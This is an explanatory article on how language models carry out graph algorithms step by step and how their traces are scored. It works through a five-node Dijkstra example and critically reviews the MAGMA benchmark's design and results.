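# Why intermediate steps matter when language models run graph algorithms

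## Graph algorithms and their intermediate steps

A graph algorithm is a fixed procedure for answering a question about a network, such as which places a traveller can reach from a starting point or which route between two places is shortest. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt the same questions in text. A user can ask for the answer alone or for every step leading to it, and this choice can change how often the answer is right. Graph algorithms are well suited to studying this effect because a short program can produce every correct intermediate step, so researchers can check each step of a model's work as well as its final answer.

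A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. In an undirected graph an edge works in both directions, in a directed graph in only one. An edge weight is a number that belongs to an edge and usually stands for a length, a time or a cost. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next, and the shortest path between two nodes is the one whose weights have the smallest sum. The simplest way to put a graph into text is an edge list, which names each edge with its weight. Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Shortest Paths*, a set of Princeton lecture slides, write out a small road network like this. The undirected graph below has five nodes and six edges:

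> A-B 4, A-C 1, B-C 2, B-D 5, C-D 8, D-E 3

An algorithm works through such an input in steps. At any moment it has to store some information, such as the best distances found so far and the nodes it has already dealt with, which together make up its state. Each step takes it from one state to the next. A trace is the written sequence of steps or states from start to finish. A doctoral thesis, *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), gives a useful test of whether a written state is complete: the algorithm must be able to compute the next state from it alone.

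### Five algorithms and what they remember

Breadth-first search (BFS) finds every node that a start node can reach. It keeps a queue, takes the node at the front, adds that node's unseen neighbours to the back, and repeats until the queue is empty. This makes it visit nodes in order of their distance from the start, counted in edges (University of Illinois, *CS/ECE 374* lecture slides, 2021). To keep track of the search, each node in the pseudocode of *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) stores flags for whether the search has found it, a distance, a predecessor (the node from which the search reached it) and a place in the queue.

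*Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) uses a much simpler version that stores one bit per node, reachable or not, and updates all nodes at once. A node becomes reachable if any neighbour already is. Starting from A in the example graph, this version needs three steps (B and C, then D, then E), while the queue version processes five nodes one after another. The length of a trace therefore depends partly on the implementation.

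Depth-first search (DFS) follows one path as far as it can, then backs up to the latest node that still has an unvisited neighbour. It must track the chain of nodes it has entered but not yet left, and whether each node is new, in progress or finished. If DFS and BFS both start at A and take neighbours in alphabetical order, they both visit A, B, C, D, E in that order. They differ only in their states, because DFS reaches C from B and D from C, whereas BFS reaches C from A and D from B.

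Dijkstra's algorithm computes the shortest distance from one start node to every other node, provided that no weight is negative. Its state holds the best distance found so far for each node (infinity at first), the predecessor on that route, and the set of unvisited nodes. In each step it picks the unvisited node u with the smallest distance. For every unvisited neighbour v it then compares the recorded distance d(v) with the distance through u, and keeps the smaller:

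> d(v) ← min( d(v), d(u) + w(u,v) )

Here w(u,v) is the weight of the edge between them. After that, u counts as visited and its distance never changes again.

Floyd-Warshall finds the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. It starts from a table of direct edges and allows paths through one more node k at a time, replacing each entry D(i,j) with D(i,k) + D(k,j) whenever that sum is smaller. In the example, allowing paths through B lowers the distance from C to D from 8 to 7. Allowing paths through C then lowers the distance from A to B from 4 to 3. The algorithm must carry the whole table from step to step, and the table grows with the square of the number of nodes, from 25 entries for five nodes to 400 for twenty.

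Prim's algorithm computes a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all nodes at the smallest total weight. It grows the tree from a start node, each time adding the lightest edge that leads to a node outside the tree. Its state records which nodes are in the tree and, for each node outside, the lightest edge that would attach it. The code closely resembles Dijkstra's. From A, both algorithms choose the same four edges in the same order (A-C, C-B, B-D, D-E), but Prim's algorithm stores 5 for node D, the weight of one edge, while Dijkstra's stores 8, the length of the whole route from A. A solver that confused the two algorithms would still name the right edges here, and the mistake would be visible only in the stored numbers.

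### Dijkstra's algorithm worked through

The table follows Dijkstra's algorithm from A. Each row gives the distances after the algorithm has processed one node.

| Node processed | A | B | C | D | E | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | |
| A | 0 | 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | first distances for B and C |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | ∞ | B: 1 + 2 = 3, less than 4; D: 1 + 8 = 9 |
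| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | ∞ | D: 3 + 5 = 8, less than 9 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 11 | E: 8 + 3 = 11 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 11 | nothing |

Two early estimates are too high. The direct edge from A to B has weight 4, but the path through C has a total weight of 3, which also shortens the paths to D and E. A solver that never corrected its estimate for B would report 4 for B, 9 for D and 12 for E, so one error would make three of the five answers wrong. Tracing the predecessors back from E gives the route A, C, B, D, E.

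The last row repeats the one before it, so the answer is complete a step before the algorithm stops. No two unvisited nodes ever tie for the smallest distance here, so every correct program that records one row per node will produce these rows. On a graph with ties, two correct programs could process nodes in different orders. A reference trace is the trace a correct program produces under fixed tie-breaking rules.

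### The same problem, posed in two ways

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

An answer-only request for the example might read:

> Edges: A-B 4, A-C 1, B-C 2, B-D 5, C-D 8, D-E 3. Give the shortest distance from A to every node. Write only the final distances.

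The correct reply is "A 0, B 3, C 1, D 8, E 11". A step-by-step request gives the same edges and changes the instruction:

> Run Dijkstra's algorithm from A. After each node you process, write down the current distances to A, B, C, D and E.

The correct reply is now the table in text form:

> after A: 0, 4, 1, ∞, ∞
> after C: 0, 3, 1, 9, ∞
> after B: 0, 3, 1, 8, ∞
> after D: 0, 3, 1, 8, 11
> after E: 0, 3, 1, 8, 11

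With the second request, the model can work out each new line from the edge list, the line above it and a record of which nodes are finished. The labels "after A", "after C" and so on provide that record. To write the 8 for node D, the model can read that B is at 3 and D is at 9, look up the edge of weight 5 between them, and compare 9 with 3 + 5. With the first request, it has to produce the 3 for node B before it has written anything about C, although the 3 depends on the route through C.

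The contrast is less clean than it looks because the answer-only reply is also a list, and the model can use earlier entries to work out later ones. When it reaches D, it can read its own "B 3, C 1" and needs only one more comparison. Asking only for the distance to E would better test how the model works without written steps.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, brought this idea to language models under the name "scratchpad". They observed that large models did well on tasks they could complete in one pass but struggled with long computations such as adding integers or executing programs. When they trained models to write the intermediate results first, performance improved greatly on tasks from long addition to running arbitrary programs. A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), describes the scratchpad as a working memory in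 which a model generates, stores and reuses intermediate results. It also cautions that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether each move from one state to the next is legal, a limitation that applies to any written trace.

### Where the supervision of steps came from

The idea of training a neural network on the steps of a graph algorithm predates the scratchpad. It belongs to a field called neural algorithmic reasoning. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) explains that this field trains networks to follow known algorithms so that they will also work on inputs larger than those in training. Most of these networks are graph neural networks, which keep a list of numbers for each node, update it with messages from other nodes, and write no text.

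In 2019, Veličković and colleagues trained such networks to imitate single steps of BFS, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford, which solves the same problem as Dijkstra's algorithm by rechecking every edge in each round. They also trained one network to predict the final shortest-path predecessors directly, with no intermediate outputs. The training graphs had 20 nodes. On graphs of 100 nodes, the best step-trained network predicted 88.8% of the final predecessors correctly, while the directly trained network predicted 78.8% correctly.

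Only part of that gain came from supervising the steps. The better network had learned BFS alongside Bellman-Ford, and when the researchers removed BFS from its training, its score on 100 nodes dropped to 81.1%, only a little above that of the directly trained network. On 20 nodes it scored 78.3%, well below the directly trained network's 95.6%.

Common data for the field arrived with Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022), in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. The benchmark takes its name from the initials of Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose textbook supplied the algorithms. From 94 candidates the researchers kept 30, including all five described above. They divide every run of an algorithm into three parts:

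- inputs, which describe the problem (for the worked example, the weighted edges and the start node A);
- hints, a time series of the algorithm's intermediate states (the rows of distances, with marks for visited nodes and for the current node);
- outputs, the final result.

The benchmark excludes numerical outputs because networks represent numbers in different ways, which makes numerical answers awkward to compare. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the distances therefore count as hints, and the output is each node's predecessor: C for B, A for C, B for D, D for E, and, by convention, A for itself. Every node also has a position number, and when an algorithm could choose freely between nodes, it takes the one with the smaller number first. The hints skip some of the textbook's smaller steps because a network can examine many nodes at once and doesn't need a loop to inspect them one by one.

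Hints are meant to supply information about the method that outputs lack. All correct sorting algorithms return the same sorted list, so a modest set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify which algorithm produced them. Hints show the network one particular way to reach the output. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that choosing hints is itself a design problem, because they must carry enough information to guide the network without needless complexity.

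Hints also don't guarantee that the network follows them. Mylonas and Spyropoulos trained the standard CLRS network on insertion sort and decoded its internal state after every step. The decoded output was fully sorted for 32 of the 64 test lists by the fourth step, but insertion sort itself finished none of them before the fourteenth. The network had found a shortcut to the output, and its predictions of the hints stayed poor.

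Two benchmarks of 2024 turned this material into text for language models. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) covers all 30 algorithms and calls the hints "traces". To fit them into the limited length of text that small models can read, it prints only one variable per step, the one that eventually becomes the output. For shortest paths that means the predecessors. The worked example in this style, with one predecessor each for A, B, C, D and E, would run:

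> A A A D E, then A C A C E, then A C A B E, then A C A B D, then A C A B D

These lines are correct and compact, but they are not a complete state. They omit the distances, so to check whether B offers a shorter way to D, a model must first add up the weights along the predecessors again. They also don't mark which nodes are finished. *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (Taylor, Cuturrufo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the other benchmark, MAGMA. Its basic step-by-step format for Dijkstra's algorithm includes the distances but not the predecessors.

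## How answers and steps are scored

Every accuracy figure for a graph algorithm depends on a rule for what counts as correct. For the worked example, a scorer could read only the last line of distances or all five. It could compare them with the correct trace or check only that each line follows from the one above. The same reply can score well under one rule and badly under another, so a claim that written steps raise accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

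### The measures

Suppose a model attempts N problems, and the reference trace of problem i has T(i) steps. Let c(i,t) be 1 if step t of the model's trace is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. Let a(i) be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Final-answer accuracy | Σᵢ a(i) / N |
| Step accuracy | Σᵢ Σₜ c(i,t) / Σᵢ T(i) |
| Mean trajectory accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ [ Σₜ c(i,t) / T(i) ] |
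| Exact trajectory accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ [ c(i,1) × c(i,2) × … × c(i,T(i)) ] |
| Prefix survival at step k | (1/N) Σᵢ [ c(i,1) × … × c(i,k) ], over problems with at least k steps |
| First-error position | the smallest t with c(i,t) = 0, averaged over runs that contain an error |
| Corrections needed | (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ [ 1 − c*(i,t) ] |

The star in the last row marks scores from a test in which the model works from correct earlier steps instead of its own.

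Step accuracy gives long traces more weight than mean trajectory accuracy does. If a model gets every step of a five-step problem right and every step of a twenty-step problem wrong, its step accuracy is 20% and its mean trajectory accuracy is 50%. Exact trajectory accuracy counts only traces with every step right, so it can't exceed mean trajectory accuracy. It also can't exceed final-answer accuracy when the last step is the answer.

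When all traces have the same length, prefix survival never rises as k grows, and at the last step it equals exact trajectory accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calls prefix survival "task accuracy" and defines horizon length as the first step at which it drops below a threshold, usually 50%.

The average position of the first error is harder to interpret because it covers only failed runs. In *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) trained two small models to choose each next action in six graph procedures and tested them on 150 graphs. One of them, a Llama model, gave a wrong final answer for BFS on 4 graphs, and the first error in its erroneous runs came around step 10. In graph colouring, which gives neighbouring nodes different colours, it failed on 30 graphs, and the first error came around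 step 24. Colouring was clearly the harder task, even though its first errors came later.

Podstawski counts corrections by showing the model each correct state in turn and recording how often its next action has to be replaced. The average count per graph is the average trace length times the error rate in this test, so it gives the same information as step accuracy, expressed in steps. For the Llama model running Dijkstra's algorithm, it is 25.47 × (1 − 0.8354), or about 4.19 corrections.

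Papers use different names for these scores, and "trajectory" is the most likely to mislead. Taylor and colleagues' trajectory accuracy for MAGMA is mean trajectory accuracy. Podstawski's "exact rollout accuracy", labeled "Traj." in the results, is a final-answer accuracy because it compares only the final answer with the reference. That answer is the complete order of visits for BFS and DFS, which reveals much of the trace, but only the last set of distances for Dijkstra's algorithm.

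### Two faulty runs of Dijkstra's algorithm

Each row in the runs below gives the distances to A, B, C, D and E, in that order. In both runs, the model makes its mistake in the second row, after it processes C. In the missed-route run, it misses the route to B through C and leaves B at 4. In the addition-slip run, it writes 10 for D instead of 9. The arithmetic in every later row is correct, given the numbers the model has already written.

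| Node processed | Reference trace | Missed route | Addition slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 4, 1, ∞, ∞ | 0, 4, 1, ∞, ∞ | 0, 4, 1, ∞, ∞ |
| C | 0, 3, 1, 9, ∞ | 0, 4, 1, 9, ∞ | 0, 3, 1, 10, ∞ |
| B | 0, 3, 1, 8, ∞ | 0, 4, 1, 9, ∞ | 0, 3, 1, 8, ∞ |
| D | 0, 3, 1, 8, 11 | 0, 4, 1, 9, 12 | 0, 3, 1, 8, 11 |
| E | 0, 3, 1, 8, 11 | 0, 4, 1, 9, 12 | 0, 3, 1, 8, 11 |

The wrong 10 disappears one row later, because the route to D through B has length 8 and replaces 9 and 10 alike. The wrong 4 is final after B's row, and D and E inherit the error. Compared with the reference trace, the runs score as follows:

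| Measure | Missed route | Addition slip |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | no | yes |
| Steps correct | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Every step correct | no | no |
| First-error position | 2 | 2 |
| Corrections needed | 1 | 1 |

The count of corrections assumes that the model would continue from the correct second row as accurately as it did from its own. Treated as a test set of two problems, the runs score 50% on final-answer accuracy, step accuracy and mean trajectory accuracy, and 0% on exact trajectory accuracy. Prefix survival is 100% at step 1 and 0% from step 2 on. Prefix survival, first-error position and exact trajectory accuracy are the same for both runs, although one error is harmless and the other makes three distances wrong.

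These scores also depend on which part of the state the trace contains. If the trace listed only predecessors, in the style of CLRS-Text, the run with the addition slip would score perfectly, because D's predecessor is C whether D's distance is 9 or 10. If it listed only the order in which nodes were processed, both runs would score perfectly. *GraphStateEval*, by Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues, uses a stricter score called step exact match, which requires the complete state at every pass through the algorithm's loop, including the queue, stack or priority queue, the visited set and the lists of neighbours. It also reports final-answer correctness, and the two scores differ persistently.

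A scorer can also give credit for single entries within a row. This gives the missed-route run 16 of 25 distances right (64%) and the addition-slip run 24 of 25 (96%). On large graphs, scores for entries can be much higher than scores for whole answers. Kujawa, Poole and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions*, estimate that a network with 92% of nodes right would get about 1% of 64-node graphs entirely right. If errors at different nodes were independent, it would get 0.92⁶⁴, or about 0.5%, entirely right.

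### Correct earlier steps or the model's own

In teacher-forced evaluation, the tester shows the model the correct earlier steps and asks for the next one. In free-running evaluation, the model starts from the problem and continues from whatever it has written. In a teacher-forced test of the model from the missed-route run, the tester would mark the second row wrong and then show the model the correct row, with B at 3. If the model continued as accurately as before, it would get four of five rows right, including the final distances. When it runs freely, it gets only one row right, and its final distances are wrong.

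Teacher forcing measures whether a model can carry out a single step when every earlier step is correct, but not whether it can complete all the steps on its own. It helps show which kinds of step are hard, since an early mistake can't affect later measurements. Final-answer accuracy under teacher forcing is especially easy to misread, because the model only has to produce the last step. In the worked example, the last row repeats the row above it, so a model that copied the previous row would get the final answer right without running Dijkstra's algorithm. Taylor and colleagues use teacher forcing for MAGMA's step-by-step format, while Kapoor and colleagues let the model run without corrections.

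Podstawski measures both in a set-up where the model only names the next action, and a separate program carries it out and writes the next state. Even in free-running mode, the model never has to copy a long state without error, but a bad choice still affects later steps.

A free-running score is often much lower than a teacher-forced one. One possible reason is that a full run succeeds only if all the necessary steps do, so the score would drop somewhat even if mistakes had no effect on later steps. Podstawski makes this point and warns against treating the gap alone as evidence that a model copes badly with its own errors. The free-running score also depends on how mistakes are distributed, since twenty mistakes on one graph spoil only one run but can spoil twenty if spread across twenty graphs, with the same step accuracy.

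To isolate the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues held everything else constant in a simpler task, a running sum of numbers that the model looks up in a list. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then compared accuracy at the same later turn. With an error-free history, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the text. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and this additional decline must come from the errors.

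### Matching the reference or following from the previous step

In the missed-route run, the row after processing D gives E a distance of 12, which doesn't match the reference value of 11. But 12 is the correct sum of the model's distance for D, which was 9, and the weight of the edge from D to E, which is 3.

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, counts a step as correct if its value follows from the model's own earlier values, even if those values are wrong. Sinha and colleagues also judge each step by its update alone. Under this rule, the missed-route run has four correct steps instead of one out of five, the same score as the addition-slip run.

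The rules can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the model in the missed-route run had written 8 for D after processing B. That matches the reference, but from its own numbers it should have found 4 + 5 = 9. *Faith and Fate* (2023) has names for these cases:

- a local error is a wrong computation from correct inputs, such as leaving B at 4;
- a propagation error is a correct computation from wrong inputs, such as the 12 for E;
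- a restoration error is a correct value from a wrong computation, such as the imagined 8 for D.

Matching against a reference counts propagation errors as mistakes and ignores restoration errors. The rule used by Panda and colleagues does the reverse. Their rule better measures how reliably a model executes a step, because it counts a single slip only once. Matching against the reference is more useful to someone who needs the distances, because it marks 12 as wrong.

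If the model breaks ties as the reference does, the choice of scoring rule can change only the measures that give credit for steps after the first error, namely step accuracy and mean trajectory accuracy. The trace is identical to the reference trace as long as every step so far follows from the one before, so the first error is at the same step under both rules. First-error position, prefix survival and exact trajectory accuracy are therefore the same under either rule, apart from rounding. Under teacher forcing, step accuracy and mean trajectory accuracy are also the same, because the earlier values are the reference values.

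### Ties

Taylor and colleagues state that algorithmic traces never have several equivalent solution paths, and they give this as a reason why automatic scoring is easy. This is true of a particular program with fixed rules, but not of the algorithms themselves. Change the weight of A-B in the example from 4 to 1, and B and C tie at distance 1 after the first row. Dijkstra's algorithm may process either one next:

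> B first: after B: 0, 1, 1, 6, ∞, then after C: 0, 1, 1, 6, ∞
>
> C first: after C: 0, 1, 1, 9, ∞, then after B: 0, 1, 1, 6, ∞

The traces are identical from there on. Both are valid, but a scorer that uses the B-first trace as its reference would mark the second row of the other trace as wrong, giving that trace a mean trajectory accuracy of 80% and an exact trajectory accuracy of zero.

Traversals have this problem even without weights, because a search can visit neighbours in any order. In the original graph, the alphabetical DFS order is A, B, C, D, E, but taking neighbours in reverse alphabetical order gives A, C, D, E, B. Comparing the two position by position gives a score of 20%, because only A matches.

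The usual remedy is to fix a rule for breaking ties. MAGMA takes its traces from the CLRS benchmark, along with the smaller-number-first rule of Veličković and colleagues, and Kapoor and colleagues also fix canonical rules. Scoring against such a rule is fair only if the model has access to it. Training on many such traces can teach the rule implicitly, but for a model without that training, the prompt needs to state it. The example prompts that Taylor and colleagues print contain no rule for ties. Some of MAGMA's formats avoid part of the problem. For instance, its BFS answers list the reachable nodes in ascending order, regardless of the search order.

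Ties can affect final answers as well as traces. Shortest distances are unique, but several routes may achieve them, and equal edge weights can allow several minimum spanning trees. To measure how common alternative solutions are, Kujawa and colleagues ran a shortest-path algorithm repeatedly with random tie-breaking and sampled five solutions per graph. All five were the same on 5-node graphs, while on 64-node graphs practically all were different, and all were correct. Two solutions count as different if even one node has a different predecessor, so they may still mostly agree, but a scorer that requires the entire reference solution would reject all but one.

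Podstawski names the single convention as a limitation. Edges have whole-number weights from 1 to 10, so ties are likely on graphs of 20 to 30 nodes. For Borůvka's algorithm, another method for minimum spanning trees, 54.67% of the Llama model's answers were spanning trees, but only 21.33% were the reference tree. The other 33.34% may include trees just as light as the reference, because the check for spanning trees ignores weight. Comparing total weights would show whether they do.

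Instead of relying on a convention, a scorer can check directly whether an answer follows the rules. *GraphInstruct* (2024) uses exact matching for most tasks but checks whether a DFS order is valid. *GraphArena* (2024) first checks that a proposed path or set of nodes meets the problem's requirements, then compares its score, such as total length, with the best possible score.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) scores entire traces with a validator for A*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that also estimates the remaining distance to a goal. The validator replays the model's trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as a move into a wall or a second visit to a finished node. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one in the model's answer. The paper's term for passing this test is trace validity. The validator does not check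 whether the trace visits nodes in the right order of priority, so a trace can pass without making the choices that A* would make.

Podstawski's validity check for Dijkstra's algorithm has a similar gap. It tests whether any recorded distance is longer than a neighbour's distance plus the weight of the edge between them. This catches the missed-route run without a reference, since B's distance of 4 is more than C's distance of 1 plus the edge weight of 2. But an answer of 0 for every node would also pass.

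### Rounding and format

Exact matching can also mark sound work wrong for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, such as rounding. Panda and colleagues allow each step a deviation of 0.1%, and under that rule the model Magistral-Small completes an average of 51.7% of a procedure before its first error. With a tolerance of 1%, the figure rises to 85.1%, so most of the apparent execution errors were approximations. Graph problems with whole-number weights largely avoid this issue. For decimal answers, *GraphInstruct* accepts a relative error of up to 3%.

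Models can break format rules on any graph. In MAGMA, Dijkstra answers must begin with the word "Distances:", followed by a list that gives the start node, the other node and the distance for each pair. The reply "A 0, B 3, C 1, D 8, E 11" has the right numbers but breaks this format. Taylor and colleagues found that missing prefixes were a consistent problem for all their models. They also recorded errors in which a model wrote node names instead of the plain numbers the format required.

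The prompt may have caused some of the wrong answers. Panda and colleagues told models to show every intermediate step but also to output only the answer between two tags, and they acknowledge the contradiction. They scored the first tagged answer. The prompt used the number 42 to illustrate the tags, and in one reply they print, the model Olmo-3-7B-Think seems to have copied it, answering 42 to a problem whose answer is 8. Accepting any tagged answer instead of the first barely changed average accuracy, so such cases were not typical. Missing answers mattered far more, as replies without a readable answer made up 28.8% of all incorrect results on 5-step procedures and 43.1% on 95-step ones. In some of these replies the model may have lost track of the procedure, and in others it may have finished but left out the tags.

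Podstawski's scorer reads only the first non-empty line of a reply and allows 64 tokens. This suits models trained to write one action per line, but it leaves little room for untrained models asked to give a short rationale before each action. Those models completed none of their 1,800 runs. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the same models also completed none when asked for the action alone, and they got some single actions right in both conditions. *GraphArena* makes format failures easier to distinguish from wrong answers by classing replies without a readable solution as "missing", separately from answers that break the rules of the problem and valid answers that fall short of the best one.

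## The MAGMA experiment on training with steps

In October 2024 Taylor and colleagues released MAGMA, the Multistep Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark, to test whether language models do better at graph algorithms when they train on the steps as well as the answers. They presented it at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and concluded that steps significantly improve performance. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the step-trained models could read the correct earlier steps when they gave their final answers. The models are long outdated, so their scores are only of historical interest.

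### Graphs, models and training

The benchmark covers BFS, DFS, Dijkstra's algorithm, Floyd-Warshall and Prim's algorithm. The researchers chose DFS and Floyd-Warshall partly because graph neural networks had struggled with them, and Prim's algorithm because hardly anyone had tested language models on minimum spanning trees. The graphs have 5 to 15, 20 or 50 nodes. They are Erdős-Rényi graphs in which each pair of nodes has a 0.5 probability of being joined by an edge. The prompt contains the edge list and, where the algorithm needs one, the start node.

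For graphs of more than six nodes, the researchers used 1,000 complete runs of an algorithm for training, 125 for validation and 125 for testing. For five-node graphs, they used 800, 112 and 112. These add up to 1,024, the number of undirected graphs on five labelled nodes, so the set apparently contains every one of them. Without the labels, only 34 different shapes remain, so almost every five-node test graph is a relabelled copy of a training graph. Every graph size in the test also occurs in training, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a model trained on small graphs handles larger ones.

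Four of the five models were small: Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with about 8 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base version and an "Instruct" version with extra training in following instructions. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned all four, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. They tested the fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, without fine-tuning. The small models' scores are averages of two runs, while GPT-4o's scores come from one.

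### Three formats

The formats differ in what the prompt contains and how much the model has to work out. The table shows each format for the worked example, at the point where Dijkstra's algorithm has processed A, C and B and is about to process D.

| Format | Contents of the prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output | edge list, start node | the final distances |
| Intermediate steps | edge list, start node, correct distances after A, C and B | the distances after D |
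| Intermediate steps with hints | the same, plus the priority queue and the visited and unvisited nodes | the distances after D |

"Hints" has a narrower meaning here than in the CLRS benchmark, where it covers all intermediate states. MAGMA turns one part of each state into the answer that the model must write, then selects hints from the remaining parts and includes them in the prompt.

A model without fine-tuning would have trouble guessing what some of these prompts require. In the printed example for Dijkstra's algorithm, the first prompt is a request for the distances, and the correct reply is an empty list because the algorithm has not yet taken a step. Fine-tuning teaches a model this convention, but without it GPT-4o could have computed every distance correctly and still got the first step wrong. The printed BFS examples are also inconsistent about whether the list of reachable nodes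 includes the start node, and under exact matching the wrong choice makes the whole answer incorrect.

### Results by algorithm

The step-trained models had higher average final-answer accuracy than the input-output models on most of the five algorithms. The benefit was larger for the three algorithms with longer traces.

| Algorithm | Final answers | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | Input-output models did well at every size. Steps brought no gain and made results less consistent on larger graphs. | Steps helped. |
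| DFS | Steps cost some accuracy. | Steps helped greatly, but accuracy declined from each step to the next. |
| Floyd-Warshall | Input-output models did fairly well on small graphs and collapsed on larger ones. Step-trained models held up better. | Accuracy fell as traces grew longer. |
| Dijkstra and Prim | Accuracy was consistently good, and steps helped. | Step-trained models dipped around the eighth step. |

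Taylor and colleagues also found that the small fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-4o. Part of this advantage must come from knowing the required format, since the scoring requires an exact match and GPT-4o was never trained on the format. The project's *MAGMA* repository also describes "partial" scores, which give credit to answers without the full template. These scores would help show how much of the advantage comes from knowing the format. According to a footnote in the paper, partial-credit results are in the appendix, but all three tables there contain exact-match scores.

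GPT-4o improved when it could reason before answering. Taylor and colleagues describe this as guiding the model through explicit intermediate steps, but the figure they cite compares answer-only replies with replies in which GPT-4o could write its own reasoning. The comparison therefore tests the effect of self-written reasoning rather than training on correct steps.

For many of the step-trained models, the researchers report a statistically significant relationship between accuracy on intermediate steps and accuracy on the final step. They don't name the statistical test or say how strong the relationship is. Even a strong relationship would not show that more accurate steps cause more accurate answers, because both accuracies can fall as graphs get larger.

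Adding hints reportedly lowered accuracy on intermediate steps, perhaps because the hints lengthen the prompt without adding much information. They supply state that a list of distances leaves out, such as which nodes the algorithm has finished, but a model can often infer this from all the earlier answers, which are already in the prompt.

Some hints may also have been confusing. In one printed BFS example, the hint shows node 2 leaving the queue with no unvisited neighbours, yet the correct list of reachable nodes grows from 0 and 1 to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The hint seems to process one node at a time, while the answer covers several such steps at once. The template for Floyd-Warshall includes a queue, which the algorithm doesn't use. If the training data had the same faults, the result is weak evidence about well-made hints.

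Taylor and colleagues cite *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) for their finding, but it is weak support. The paper studied graph neural networks. Hints had helped those networks follow the algorithm but had improved their final outputs less, and the paper introduced a method that used hints to improve results on larger inputs. A closer precedent is *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022), which found that hints mostly lowered final accuracy out of distribution, though it also studied graph networks.

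### Types of error

Taylor and colleagues sorted the mistakes into four types:

- missing prefix: the answer lacks its opening label, such as "Distances:";
- false negative: a node or edge that belongs in the answer is absent;
- hallucination: the answer contains a node or edge that doesn't belong there;
- invalid item: an entry has the wrong format, such as a node's name in place of its number.

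They counted every false negative and every hallucination, but only the first missing prefix or invalid item in a reply. This makes the totals hard to compare across error types. An empty reply to a Floyd-Warshall problem with 15 nodes could add 105 false negatives, one for each pair of nodes, while a reply full of badly formatted entries adds only one invalid item.

Invalid items were the rarest type of error overall, though DFS produced relatively many of them in both input-output and step-trained models. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the way DFS answers represent connected components, the separate pieces of a graph. Their printed DFS example encloses the component in round brackets at every step except the last, which uses square brackets. A model that learned to use round brackets could fail when the notation changes.

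Weaker models left out correct entries more often than they added false ones. Input-output models more often added false entries, and they made more errors of both kinds than step-trained models. The researchers take this as a sign that training on steps teaches a model which nodes to leave out. For Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, they also give a simpler explanation, that input-output models probably wrote the final solution when the prompt asked for an intermediate one.

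In the worked example, the correct distances after processing A are 4 for B and 1 for C. If the scorer compares whole entries, a model that wrote the final distances instead (3 for B, 1 for C, 8 for D and 11 for E) would have one missing entry and three extra ones. It would make these four errors even though it had correctly solved the problem it was trained on.

### Final answers that need little computation

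Models trained with steps are tested with teacher forcing, which means they receive the correct earlier steps as input. At the last step they therefore have to make only one more move, while a model that starts from just the edge list has to make every move itself.

Sometimes even that move is unnecessary, because the last answer repeats the one before it and a model could copy it. All three answers are identical in the printed Floyd-Warshall example, as are both answers in one of the printed BFS traces.

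Taylor and colleagues report no copying baseline, but one could easily be computed from the test data alone. Its final-answer accuracy is r, the share of test traces whose last two answers are the same. If a step-trained model has a final-answer accuracy of a, then its accuracy on the remaining traces, where the answer changes at the last step, is at least (a − r)/(1 − r). For example, if r is 80% and a is 85%, the model could be getting as few as 25% of those remaining traces right.

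The likely value of r differs between algorithms:

| Algorithm | End of the printed trace | Would copying work on MAGMA's graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| BFS | repeats in one example, changes in another | Always, if there is one answer per processed node, because the last node never adds anything |
| DFS | one node joins the component | Not if every trace ends this way |
| Dijkstra | one distance is new | Probably in most cases |
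| Floyd-Warshall | repeats | Rarely on larger graphs |
| Prim | two edges are new | Not if the answers list only edges already in the tree |

The printed trace for Dijkstra's algorithm has four answers for four nodes and starts with an empty list, so each answer seems to give the distances just before the algorithm processes the next node. The last answer then differs from the one before only if the algorithm finds a shorter route to the last node through the second-to-last node. This happens in the worked example because E's only edge leads to D. In MAGMA's dense graphs, the last node usually has many neighbours closer to the start, and the algorithm will normally have found its shortest route through one of them already.

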